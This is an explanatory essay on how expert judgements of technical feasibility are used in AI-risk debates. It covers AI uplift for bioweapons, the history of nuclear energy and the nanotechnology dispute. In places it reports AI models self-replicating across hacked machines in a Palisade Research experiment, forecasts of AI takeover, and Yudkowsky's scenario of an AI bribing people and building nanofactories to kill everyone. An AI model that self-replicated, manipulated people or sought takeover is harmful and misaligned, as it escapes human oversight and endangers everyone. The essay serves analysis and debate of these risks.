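# Expert judgements of what is technically possible, as evidence in debates about AI risk

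## What a feasibility judgement is and how both sides use one

A feasibility judgement is a specialist's statement that some technical feat is possible or out of reach, often with a date or a probability. Much of the public argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on such statements, because the worst of those dangers have not occurred and nobody wants to wait to find out whether they will. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, for instance, wants defences against AI-enabled biological weapons in place before such weapons become "demonstrably effective". Readers who take that advice and readers who decide that the defences are a waste of money both have to rely on somebody's judgement of what will become possible.

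Biological weapons also provide a typical pair of opposed judgements. Dario Amodei, a biologist by training who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI models were "likely now approaching the point" where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, though not one in biology, through the whole process of producing a bioweapon. Three months later Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, compared viruses to the world's finest clocks. He asked in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) whether anyone thought a do-it-yourself person "could disassemble a Swiss watch and then reassemble it".

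Amodei's statement supports taking precautions. Anthropic runs filters that detect and block weapon-related answers, which account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models, and Amodei thinks it may soon be time for a law on the subject. The watch example supports the opposite case. If untrained people cannot do the handwork, a chatbot that explains the steps adds little danger, and there is less reason to restrict it.

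Yet the two men disagree about less than the quotations suggest. Palacios told the newspaper that AI in the hands of experienced actors did concern him. Amodei qualified his claim with the word "approaching", and he imagines a model coaching someone for weeks or months and fixing mistakes as they come up, much as technical support does with a broken computer. They disagree about whether such coaching can replace years of laboratory experience, which is a much narrower question than whether AI-assisted bioweapons are "possible".

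### Four claims under one word

"Possible" can mean that physical law allows a thing, that people could build it with existing materials and known methods, or that a given actor, such as a state, a laboratory or a novice, could do it. People also often hear the word as a claim that somebody will do it by a given date.

Palacios's watch example shows how wide the gap can be between what is physically possible and what a particular person can do. Physical law allows a Swiss watch to be assembled, and watchmakers do it every working day, but most people who took one apart would never get it running again.

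Fewer arguments rest on physical law than appear to. Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on a computer, holds that the laws of physics and biology limit what an AI-designed virus could be, so one that is both highly lethal and highly contagious is unlikely, according to Belshaw (2026), in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina describes the same trade-off in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026): Ebola can kill up to 90% of the people it infects but needs close contact to spread, while measles spreads better than any other virus but kills far fewer of those it infects. But she adds that getting around the trade-off is very hard, not impossible. The trade-off is therefore a claim about known methods, and better methods could overturn it.

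Physical law appears to allow "mirror life", organisms whose molecules have the opposite handedness to those of all existing life, but nobody can make it today. A 2024 scientific report that Amodei cites judged that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Doubts about human-level AI are also often about how to build it, not whether physical law allows it. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers dismissed company leaders' claims that human-level AI was imminent. The dispute was over whether it would emerge from current machine-learning techniques. Even if sceptics are right about those techniques, human-level AI could still be developed another way.

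A claim about what someone can do needs to specify the task as well as the person. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, told The New York Times that experienced actors often have less trouble making a virus than turning it into a weapon. So the claim that "a skilled biologist could do it" may be true of making the virus but not of carrying out an attack.

The boldest feasibility judgements give a date. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would be in charge on Earth and nobody could stop them. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had put the chance that the world would end in 2030 at 0%, according to Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, who also notes that Nvidia's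 chips power much of the industry. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also rejects extinction by 2030. But Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, grants that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, so quoting him against the possibility of superintelligence misreads him.

A prediction of when something will happen also depends on motive, because somebody has to want to do it. Amodei thinks the best objection to his warning is that the people whom AI could help to build a weapon may never choose to, and he would bet against attacks happening the instant they become widely possible.

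The four claims have a logical order. If a novice builds a certain weapon by 2030, then a novice was able to, the means existed by then, and physical law allowed it. None of these implications holds in reverse. So a consistent person can't give any of the claims a higher probability than a claim it implies. To use invented figures, someone might give 99% to the claim that physical law allows the weapon, 80% to the claim that the means will exist by 2030, 20% to the claim that a novice could then use them, and 2% to the claim that one will. This person could sound like an alarmist or a sceptic, depending on whether someone quotes only the 99% or only the 2%.

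### What a demonstration settles

A demonstration is a documented case of somebody doing the thing in question under stated conditions. A claim that something cannot be done covers every attempt anyone might make, so a single success refutes it, but only under the conditions tested.

In May 2026 the group Palisade Research reported that AI models had broken into a chain of computers, copied themselves across and started working replicas, which then continued the attack. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the researchers told the models to replicate, gave them the software tools, and directed them at machines with deliberate security holes. The result shows that an AI model can copy itself from one machine to another. Jeff Watkins, an AI specialist at a consultancy, still told Live Science that self-replication by something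 as powerful as Mythos, a large Anthropic model, was "not currently feasible", because it would take too much computing power. Palisade's result does not contradict his judgement, which was about a much larger model and monitored networks.

Some demonstrations prove less than they seem to. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT how to assemble a pathogen capable of mass death. It gave him accurate instructions, including which materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces into test tubes, and a colleague carried them in a box into a White House meeting. This proved that a chatbot could supply correct instructions and that an expert could obtain the parts. But nobody had assembled the pathogen, and Esvelt is an expert, so the demonstration did not show whether a novice could make one. Kovac reports in *AI just created a virus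 not found in nature* that an AI tool's designs for a virus that kills *E. coli* bacteria did better in laboratory tests than expected. That result refutes the belief that AI could not design a working virus, but it does not show whether AI could design one that infects people.

Failures prove less than successes do. A failed attempt strictly refutes only the claim that this attempt would work. The New York Times mentions a study, backed by AI companies, in which chatbots helped novices learn certain laboratory skills but gave little help with the range of complex tasks required to make a virus from scratch. That result counts against those novices succeeding with those chatbots, but it cannot rule out success with a better model or a more persistent novice. A failure is still evidence against the broader claim, and its strength depends on how probable success would have been if the claim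 were true (statisticians express this as a Bayes factor).

If nobody has tried something, there are no failed attempts from which to judge how hard it is. Since 1970 there have been only a few dozen biological attacks, all fairly small. Amodei's explanation is that people with the skill to release a plague tend to have careers, stable lives and no wish to do it. To the extent that he is right, this record is weak evidence of how difficult such attacks are, or of what a less stable person could do with expert help.

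### Who judges, and how to score the judgement

A domain expert has training and working experience in the subject at issue, as Palacios has with viruses, and can use that knowledge to identify obstacles. A superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of accurate forecasts in tournaments.

The usual score is calibration, the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance, and all ten questions have since resolved, meaning the outcomes are known. If about seven of the events happened, the forecaster was well calibrated. If only three did, the forecaster was overconfident, and if all ten did, underconfident. But ten is a small sample. Even if every event really had a 70% chance and the events were independent, five or fewer would happen about 15% of the time, and three or fewer about 1%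 of the time. Good calibration also doesn't require much knowledge, since someone who gives heads a 50% chance before every toss of a fair coin is well calibrated.

This bears on a dispute from autumn 2026 between Huang and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. Hinton puts the risk of human extinction through AI within the next few decades at 10% to 20%. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Huang's reply that all of Hinton's predictions "have been wrong". Hinton responded that he was not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Citing someone's record is a fair argument, provided that somebody has counted the correct predictions as well as the wrong ones. No single outcome can show that 10% was the wrong number, but one event would refute Huang's 0%.

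A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Uplift is how much more successful a person is at a task with AI than without it. A model can do very well on a benchmark and still provide little uplift. The New York Times reports that ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a set of difficult questions about laboratory protocols. Anthropic treats such a result as a quiz score and has measured uplift separately, in controlled trials of how much AI helps people plan a hypothetical bioweapons acquisition compared with using the internet.

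Uplift figures can't be interpreted without knowing the baseline chance of success. Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements pointed to "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Tripling raises a 1% chance to 3% and a 20% chance to 60%.

A novice's starting point depends largely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Palacios's watch argument relies on tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on their own laboratory experience to answer arguments of this kind. They distinguish manual techniques such as pipetting and sterile work, which take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, from diagnosing a failure that no manual describes, which takes years to learn. They think the simplest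 path to misuse needs only the foundational skills. Domain experts therefore disagree about which of these skills a dangerous outcome requires.

### Two general arguments

The particular quotations rest on two rules of thumb about whom to believe. One is that specialists should be believed because they know the obstacles best. Cantrill (2026) defends this rule in *Fool's Expertise* with a failed forecast. In 2016 Hinton said that nobody should train more radiologists because AI would soon read the scans. Radiologists are still at work, and Cantrill's explanation is that Hinton knew about neural networks but had not asked what radiologists do besides reading images. Cantrill argues that catastrophes involve long chains of causes that cross many fields, so understanding one link is not enough to understand the whole chain.

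Cantrill points to a study of extinction risk by the research institute RAND as a model. Its three researchers spoke to 11 RAND experts, including six in biotechnology and two in nuclear weapons, and deliberately to none in AI. They asked what capabilities an AI system would need to cause each disaster. This is a sensible way to find the obstacles, but it leaves open whether AI will acquire those capabilities, and any claim with a date attached depends on that too. The point about links and chains also applies to biologists. A virologist who says that chatbots will not get a novice past the difficult steps is partly forecasting what chatbots will be able to do.

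The rival argument is that specialists have often called something impossible shortly before somebody did it. Its classic form is a law that the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed in a 1962 essay. As EBSCO's *Clarke's three laws* gives it, a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call something impossible. Writers on AI risk often cite the physicist Enrico Fermi, who first responded to the idea of a nuclear chain reaction with "Nuts!" If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* asks what physical argument he could have had for that response. Hinton makes a similar argument when he recalls that rogue AI agents that talk to each other were dismissed as science fiction a few years before they appeared.

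Clarke's law applies less widely than its popularity suggests, because it concerns flat denials that something is possible, and neither Palacios nor Marcus has made one. It also rests on remembered cases, and people mostly remember such denials when they turn out to be wrong. The radiology story, used as evidence against Hinton, has the same defect, since critics picked that one forecast because it failed.

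The two rules can both be true, and a record of forecasts could show it. If specialists know the obstacles best, they should forecast better than outsiders in their own field. If they also tend to mistake a present obstacle for a permanent one, events they gave a 5% chance should happen much more often than 5% of the time.

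## Nuclear energy, 1933 to 1954

Writers on AI risk who distrust experts' claims that something is impossible often cite the history of nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that people who hoped to get power from atoms were talking "moonshine". The next day the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By December 1942 a reactor was running in Chicago, and in August 1945 the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs.

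People usually tell this as the story of a great specialist, Rutherford, who called nuclear energy impossible hours before Szilard saw how to release it. The outline is correct, but whether the story is fair depends on what Rutherford said and what Szilard still lacked.

### What Rutherford said

Printed versions of Rutherford's remark differ. In the Times report of 12 September, reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he said that a proton striking an atom could release far more energy than it had carried, but that on average "we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He called the method poor and inefficient, and said that anyone who looked to it for power was talking moonshine. Nature's account of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), omits this reasoning but includes his warning that hopes of power from atomic transmutations were "the merest moonshine".

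Another newspaper version limits the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. The broadest wording comes from a 1939 biography, quoted in an editors' note to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968). In it, Rutherford says that scientists cannot control atomic energy to any commercial extent, "and I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so". In his native New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), under the headline "A theory exploded", reported without qualification that experiments had proved the hopes for atomic energy to be moonshine.

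In The Times' version, Rutherford correctly judged a known method. Protons and nuclei both carry positive charge, so they repel each other. At the same session, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described a machine that used 700 kilovolts to drive protons at lithium and split some of the nuclei. Nearly all the protons missed or lost their energy on the way, and the machine used far more energy on those than the few hits released. Backreaction compares producing energy this way to making antimatter at the particle laboratory CERN to fuel an engine.

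### What a chain reaction needs

A source of power needs a reaction that keeps itself going, as a fire does when burning wood heats the wood beside it. Szilard thought of using neutrons, which Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick had discovered the year before. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two could split two more nuclei and release four neutrons, and so on. Edward Teller, who helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, said in an interview for Web of Stories that there would be about a thousand neutrons after ten steps and a million after twenty.

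Whether a chain reaction keeps going depends on the multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of neutrons from one step that cause a splitting in the next. One neutron becomes *k*ⁿ neutrons after *n* steps. If *k* is 0.9, a thousand neutrons shrink to about 350 after ten steps and about five after fifty, and the reaction dies out. Neutrons that escape through the surface or that other atoms absorb do not count towards *k*. So even the right element sustains a reaction only in a large enough lump, the smallest of which is called the critical mass.

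In 1933 nobody knew of an element that gave off more neutrons than it absorbed. Szilard's first candidate was beryllium, which appeared unstable because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted to test all 92 elements and estimated that this would cost £2,000. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried but failed to raise the money. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though perhaps he would in Russia. A history from OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, notes that Szilard was little known among nuclear physicists and found little support.

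Szilard applied for a patent in the spring of 1934. The application described the idea of a critical size and mentioned uranium and thorium as elements unstable enough to release energy by breaking up. He assigned the patent to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it secret.

Szilard had foreseen more than Rutherford, but by late 1938 he had given up on a nuclear chain reaction. His last candidate element, indium, had failed, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that a uranium nucleus splits in two when it absorbs a neutron. Physicists soon named this fission, and it made Szilard's idea workable. He heard the news in January and on the 26th sent a telegram to cancel his letter. Retellings tend to leave out that he had given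 up.

### "Nuts!" and ten per cent

In early 1939, more than five years after Szilard's walk, Enrico Fermi had just arrived at Columbia University in New York. According to Szilard, the physicist Isidor Rabi took Fermi a message that splitting uranium very probably released neutrons, that this might lead to bombs, and that the work should stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, and that by remote he meant 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

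According to Szilard, Fermi had already thought of a chain reaction independently and discussed it at a private meeting in Washington before Rabi brought him the message. Fermi's "Nuts!" may have referred to the bombs or to the secrecy. His 10% was a guess about whether fission releases spare neutrons, which nobody had yet measured.

Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected neutrons from uranium fission in a measurement that took one afternoon. Fermi also detected them, using a different experimental design. The result counts against Fermi's 10% estimate. If a second physicist had estimated 90%, the result would have been nine times as probable on that physicist's view as on Fermi's, a Bayes factor of nine.

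A few months later, the visiting physicist George Placzek correctly told Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson that natural uranium in ordinary water would not sustain a chain reaction. They had tested the mixture and were inclined to think it would. Placzek explained that the water absorbed too many neutrons, and that with less water the uranium itself would absorb too many. Szilard took him seriously and began to calculate with graphite instead, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water.

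Graphite worked as a moderator in the first reactor. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes 45,000 graphite blocks stacked with some 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. On 2 December 1942, Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000 times, although the multiplication factor *k* was only 1.0006. Anderson, who worked on the pile, later wondered how Szilard came to invent the chain reaction and Fermi came to build it.

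### The story in arguments about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, tell the story on the website of their book, If Anyone Builds It. They conclude that somebody can sometimes see that a technology is possible before everyone else does, and that even a renowned expert's first intuitions are a poor guide to drastic change. They reject the idea that every remote danger deserves attention, because they think a small enough chance is not worth thinking about, and they do not consider 10% remote.

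Their account goes from the street crossing in 1933 to "Nuts!" without mentioning fission, which makes Fermi seem to dismiss the bare idea of a chain reaction. The answer to their question about his physical argument is that nobody had yet measured the crucial quantity. They also write that Fermi wanted to publish and lost the argument. Szilard, however, recalled that Fermi first gave way to the majority but insisted on publishing once a French team had printed its own results, and that the head of the Columbia department decided in Fermi's favour. The papers came out in April 1939.

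The first lesson still holds after these corrections, with a qualification. In 1933 Szilard did see that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, which most physicists did not. But he also hoped that beryllium and indium would work, and neither did. His method was good for finding a possibility worth testing but poor for predicting which element would work or when.

In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the physics establishment held that nuclear weapons could never happen, and "it went from never to sixteen hours". He uses the episode to criticise colleagues who won't think about losing control of AI. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes a related passage from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, about a report in which AI researchers called superhuman robots probably impossible. Russell objected that they gave no evidence, and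 that "we cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity".

Sixteen hours is the time between Rutherford's speech and Szilard's idea for a chain reaction. A working chain reaction took another nine years. Russell says five or six, which fits the neutron measurement of 1939 better than the Chicago pile. The sixteen-hour figure is also a reconstruction, since Szilard's taped recollections place the walk on which he had the idea only at "about the time of" the meeting where Rutherford spoke. Russell doubts that AI could advance so suddenly, because he thinks it needs more than one breakthrough.

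The phrase "establishment physics" also obscures a disagreement among experts. Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford on radioactivity, had warned about atomic weapons for years. UnHerd describes the position of an educated reader in the 1930s, who had two eminent experts contradicting each other and an H. G. Wells novel with atomic bombs in it. That reader could not have settled the question by deferring to "the experts".

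Rutherford may not have meant what he said. The historian John Jenkin, whose study Backreaction quotes, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and "was adopting a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible weapon. Some evidence supports this. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that Rutherford feared the release of nuclear energy before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. Nature's account of the Leicester speech calls the neutron "a very powerful weapon of research", and the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* notes that The Times also briefly mentioned using neutrons to transmute nuclei.

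Other accounts suggest that Rutherford's doubts were sincere. The University of Auckland's *Happy Birthday, Ernest Rutherford* says he saw little practical use in his work until new discoveries changed his mind shortly before he died in 1937. Teller remembered hearing him spend twenty minutes or more on the folly of people who expected nuclear energy. As Teller recalled it, Rutherford's reason was that nuclei are so hard to bring together, which is true of protons but irrelevant to neutrons. Teller was an old man when he gave this account and could not date the talk, but the reasoning matches the report in The Times. Rutherford could have feared nuclear energy and still thought it remote, so his fear alone does not establish the policy of concealment that Jenkin attributes to him.

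If Jenkin is right, the speech is poor evidence of what Rutherford believed, and the lesson is about experts' motives for speaking in public. If Jenkin is wrong, Rutherford made a sound judgement about proton beams and, at least in the biography's version, extended it to every method anyone might find. According to the New York Review of Books, Szilard objected to that extension because even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent. In either case, this one remembered example does not show how often experts are wrong when they say something is impossible.

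### Evidence from the wrong conditions

In 1940 Scientific American published J. Harrington's article "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". It reported a French experiment on a large mass of uranium under water, in which the chain reaction died out because the neutrons were moving too fast to split many more nuclei. The French team cautioned that this might apply only to their own set-up, but Harrington wrote that most scientists thought it very likely true in general.

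*Don’t Worry*, a commentary by the catastrophic-risk researcher Anders Sandberg, explains the mistake: "the natural state is not a reliable indicator of the technical state". The evidence was solid for the conditions that the French team had tested, but engineers can change conditions on purpose. They can make a reactor by slowing the neutrons with a moderator such as graphite, or a bomb by using a material that fast neutrons split readily.

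Yudkowsky and Soares find the same error among people who defend Fermi by saying he could reasonably have argued that the Earth's uranium had never exploded. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody had arranged that uranium to explode.

Sandberg says that an argument from failure under known conditions works only if nobody can change the conditions, the result extends smoothly beyond them, or the impossibility bears directly on the risk. Harrington's argument failed the first two tests because of moderators and plutonium. Sandberg sees a parallel in the claim that AI will stay safe because it is too unreliable to improve itself, and asks whether someone could find the AI equivalent of a moderator. He adds that AI systems might always make things up and still be dangerous, since people make things up too.

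The diagnosis fits the 1940 article better than it fits Rutherford, whose proton beams were artificial. Both arguments generalise from one set of conditions to all conditions. Sandberg's test can show that an argument for "impossible" is bad, but it doesn't show that the invention is possible. Researchers still had to find graphite and plutonium, and for many hoped-for inventions nobody has found an equivalent.

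### How a calculation changed minds

By early 1940 physicists knew that fission released spare neutrons, but nobody had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, and most doubted that one could power a bomb. Niels Bohr had worked out that slow neutrons mainly split uranium-235, a form that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Edward Teller later recalled Bohr saying that nobody could separate enough of it without turning the whole country into a factory. Estimates of the weight of a natural uranium bomb ran to many tons, too heavy for any aircraft to carry.

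Otto Frisch, an Austrian refugee in Birmingham, had just written in a review for chemists that a bomb would be prohibitively expensive, if not impossible. Then he asked how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. His colleague Rudolf Peierls had a formula for critical mass, and when they put in their best guess of how readily uranium-235 splits, they got about 600 grams. In March 1940 they set this out in a short memorandum for the British government, with an estimate of the explosion's size and a warning that Germany might be doing the same work.

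Frisch and Peierls's estimate of 600 grams was far too low. A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs roughly 50 kilograms, about eighty times as much, and the separation method they proposed did not work for uranium either. They were still right that a bomb was feasible, because experts had argued against one on the assumption that it would need tons of uranium, and an aircraft can easily carry 50 kilograms.

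The memorandum also changed opinion because it reached people who could act on it. Mark Oliphant, who had spoken after Rutherford at the Leicester meeting in 1933, passed it on. The British government set up a committee under G. P. Thomson, one of the physicists whom Szilard had failed to interest years before, which reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, left the report unread in his safe. Oliphant flew to the United States, discovered this, and took the case to other American scientists.

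Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's uranium project, shows what an expert could believe without that calculation. On 6 August 1945 he and nine other German scientists were prisoners at Farm Hall, a bugged English country house. When they heard about Hiroshima, he at first refused to believe that the bomb had anything to do with uranium. That evening he told Hahn that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. Hahn reminded him that he had once said 50 kilograms.

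Heisenberg had assumed that the sphere of uranium must be large enough for a neutron to stay inside it through about eighty doublings. But a bomb can lose many of its neutrons as long as fission produces them faster than they are lost. About a week later he gave his fellow prisoners a lecture in which he used the right method and got a far smaller mass. Historians still argue about what he had known during the war. His disbelief on the first evening was at least consistent with his estimate, since nobody could have separated a ton of uranium-235.

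### A denial that held, and a bomb that was too big

In 1942 Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and spread the reaction around the world. Writers on AI sometimes describe this episode as scientists gambling with everyone's lives. An often-quoted limit on acceptable risk, three chances in a million, comes from a later interview with the physicist Arthur Compton, and there are good reasons to doubt his account.

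The physicists dealt with the worry by calculation during the war. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller himself wrote up the full argument in 1946, in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Like a neutron chain reaction, a fire in the air would keep going only if each step could set off the next. Fusion adds energy, but hot electrons radiate it away as light that does little to heat the nitrogen. The paper compares the rates of energy gain and loss over the whole range of temperatures.

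Much about these reactions was unknown, so the authors adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". They assumed that every sufficiently violent collision of nitrogen nuclei led to fusion, and that each fusion released the most energy possible. Even then, the energy losses were always at least 1.6 times the gains, and at lower temperatures they were thousands of times larger.

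The low safety factor of 1.6 applied only at temperatures of billions of degrees. A bomb would have had to heat a sphere of air many metres across to such a temperature, which was far beyond any bomb then planned. The air would also cool as it expanded, and a further way for electrons to lose energy raised the safety factor again. The paper still ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". States have since exploded hydrogen bombs some two thousand times as powerful as the first atomic test without igniting the atmosphere.

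This denial was broader than Rutherford's. He had judged one method, and somebody found another. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked what would happen at any temperature an engineer might reach, so they had already considered the conditions that a cleverer bomb designer could change. That meets the first of Sandberg's requirements. They could still have left something out of the physics, and their calculation could not show how likely that was.

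Even equally skilled experts sometimes omit things. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 5 or 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that the fuel contained two forms of lithium, and that the designers counted on reactions in lithium-6 but wrongly treated lithium-7 as inert. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died later that year.

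The error at Bikini was a factor of about two and a half to three, which is larger than the safety factor of 1.6 in the ignition argument. The two numbers measure different things, but the comparison shows why the safety factor alone could not have been enough to support that argument. The argument was strong because its authors deliberately erred towards danger where they had to guess, and because no bomb could heat enough air. The Bravo designers had made a best estimate, with no such allowance for a reaction they had missed.

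### Who was right about which claim

Rutherford was right about known methods, and he made no mistake about physical law, since he did not deny that the energy existed. If the biography's wording is accurate, he also forecast that scientists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy to a commercial extent. That forecast proved wrong in the 1950s, when the first nuclear power stations began to supply electricity. Szilard was right in 1933 that physical law might allow a chain reaction, but he was wrong that beryllium would provide one. He was also wrong in December 1938, when he concluded that he had no way to make a chain reaction work.

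In 1939 Fermi made a judgement about physical law when he gave a 10% probability that fission releases neutrons. It does, so his estimate was too low. In 1942 he made a claim about what his own team could do that day, and he was right to within twelve inches of control rod movement. Placzek was right about water and natural uranium, and made no claim about graphite.

Frisch and Peierls correctly judged that people could build a bomb, although they were wrong about how to do it. Bohr was right about the effort needed, since the American project employed more than a hundred thousand people, but he had not expected any country to make that effort. Heisenberg underestimated what the Americans could do, but he and his colleagues were right about Germany when they told its government in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war.

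Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made a claim about physical law, and it has held. The designers of Castle Bravo were right on all four counts: physical law allowed the bomb, the methods existed, their laboratory could build it, and it detonated when planned. They were wrong about its explosive yield, and asking only whether the bomb was possible would not have revealed that mistake.

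## Molecular nanotechnology, a dispute no experiment has settled

Molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building things by putting molecules in place one at a time, has been in dispute since the 1980s. No experiment has settled the matter, as experiments settled the main arguments about nuclear energy when Szilard and Zinn detected the neutrons and Fermi's pile ran. The nanotechnology dispute matters to arguments about AI because one well-known account of how an AI could kill everyone uses this technology as its main example.

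### What Drexler proposed

Chemists normally make a substance by mixing molecules in a liquid or gas and letting them collide at random. Drexler (1986), in *Engines of Creation*, proposed machines called assemblers that would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at a chosen spot. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reports that Drexler expected assemblers to build anything with absolute precision and no pollution. He also warned that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

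The proposal depends on assemblers that can copy themselves. At a billion atoms a second, one assembler would need about 1.6 million years to build a gram of diamond. If it first built a copy of itself, and the copies did the same, thirty doublings would produce about a billion assemblers, which could together build the gram in thirteen hours. The fear of "gray goo", runaway machines that turn living matter into more of themselves, is based on the same arithmetic.

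In *Nanosystems* (1992), a book based on his doctoral thesis, Drexler described a computer-controlled factory that could fit on a desk. Tiny positioning devices would join molecules by pressing them together, a process he called mechanosynthesis. Conveyors would carry the parts, and larger devices would join them into bigger ones. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* lists natural gas and propane among the possible raw materials. Such a factory could build more factories, but Drexler said it would contain no swarms of roaming nanobots.

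### Why an AI would want it

In *AGI ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable AI could gain overwhelming power "independent of human infrastructure". An AI that killed everyone would need that independence, because it would lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips.

Yudkowsky's example starts with an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. The AI then persuades or bribes somebody to mix the proteins, which form a first, crude nanofactory. The factory builds "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. These machines spread on the wind, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence would find a method at least this good. He picked nanotechnology because he thinks detailed analysis, much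 of it Drexler's, has shown what is physically attainable.

Each step in the example is a separate feasibility judgement. Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and says he has heard this less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. AlphaFold 2 weakened that objection, but it has no bearing on whether a protein factory could build machines out of something other than protein.

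### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his work in nanotechnology but rejected its central idea. In his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and answered "never".

Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm*, copied out the core of Smalley's argument for a mailing list. A chemical bond depends on the exact position of every atom nearby, so Smalley reasoned that a robot adding one atom would have to control all the others too, with an arm for each. The arms would not fit, because they are made of atoms themselves and the reaction takes place in a space about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across. He called this the fat fingers problem.

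Smalley presented his fingers argument as a limit set by physical law, and it is sound against a machine with one finger per atom. Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such a machine. Atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so a tool that holds the molecule need not hold each atom. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) adds that many reactions involve only two reactants, one fixed to a surface and the other on a single tip. Ho and Lee had joined molecules this way with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose sharp tip can image and move single atoms. Their experiment, which the book cites, refutes the claim that controlled chemistry always needs many fingers.

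The sticky fingers problem is that an atom may stick to the tool when it should be released. Smalley called this problem fundamental too, but he wrote only that release would "often be impossible", whereas a physical law against release would prevent it every time. Freitas and Merkle point to the ribosome, the molecular machine in every cell that adds amino acids to a protein one by one and releases them. This example refutes the general claim, but it does not show that a particular tool would release carbon onto diamond, which is an engineering question about which bond breaks first.

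Researchers have tried to answer that question with computer simulations. A computational physicist who writes as titotal describes one attempt in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). A simulated tool held a pair of carbon atoms with two germanium atoms, pressed the pair onto a diamond surface and pulled away. Pulling away with the carbon still attached took less energy than leaving it on the surface, and the tool failed four times out of five. With silicon in place of germanium, it failed every time. In a later simulation, which its authors considered more realistic, the germanium tool succeeded every time, but titotal finds that result hard to believe.

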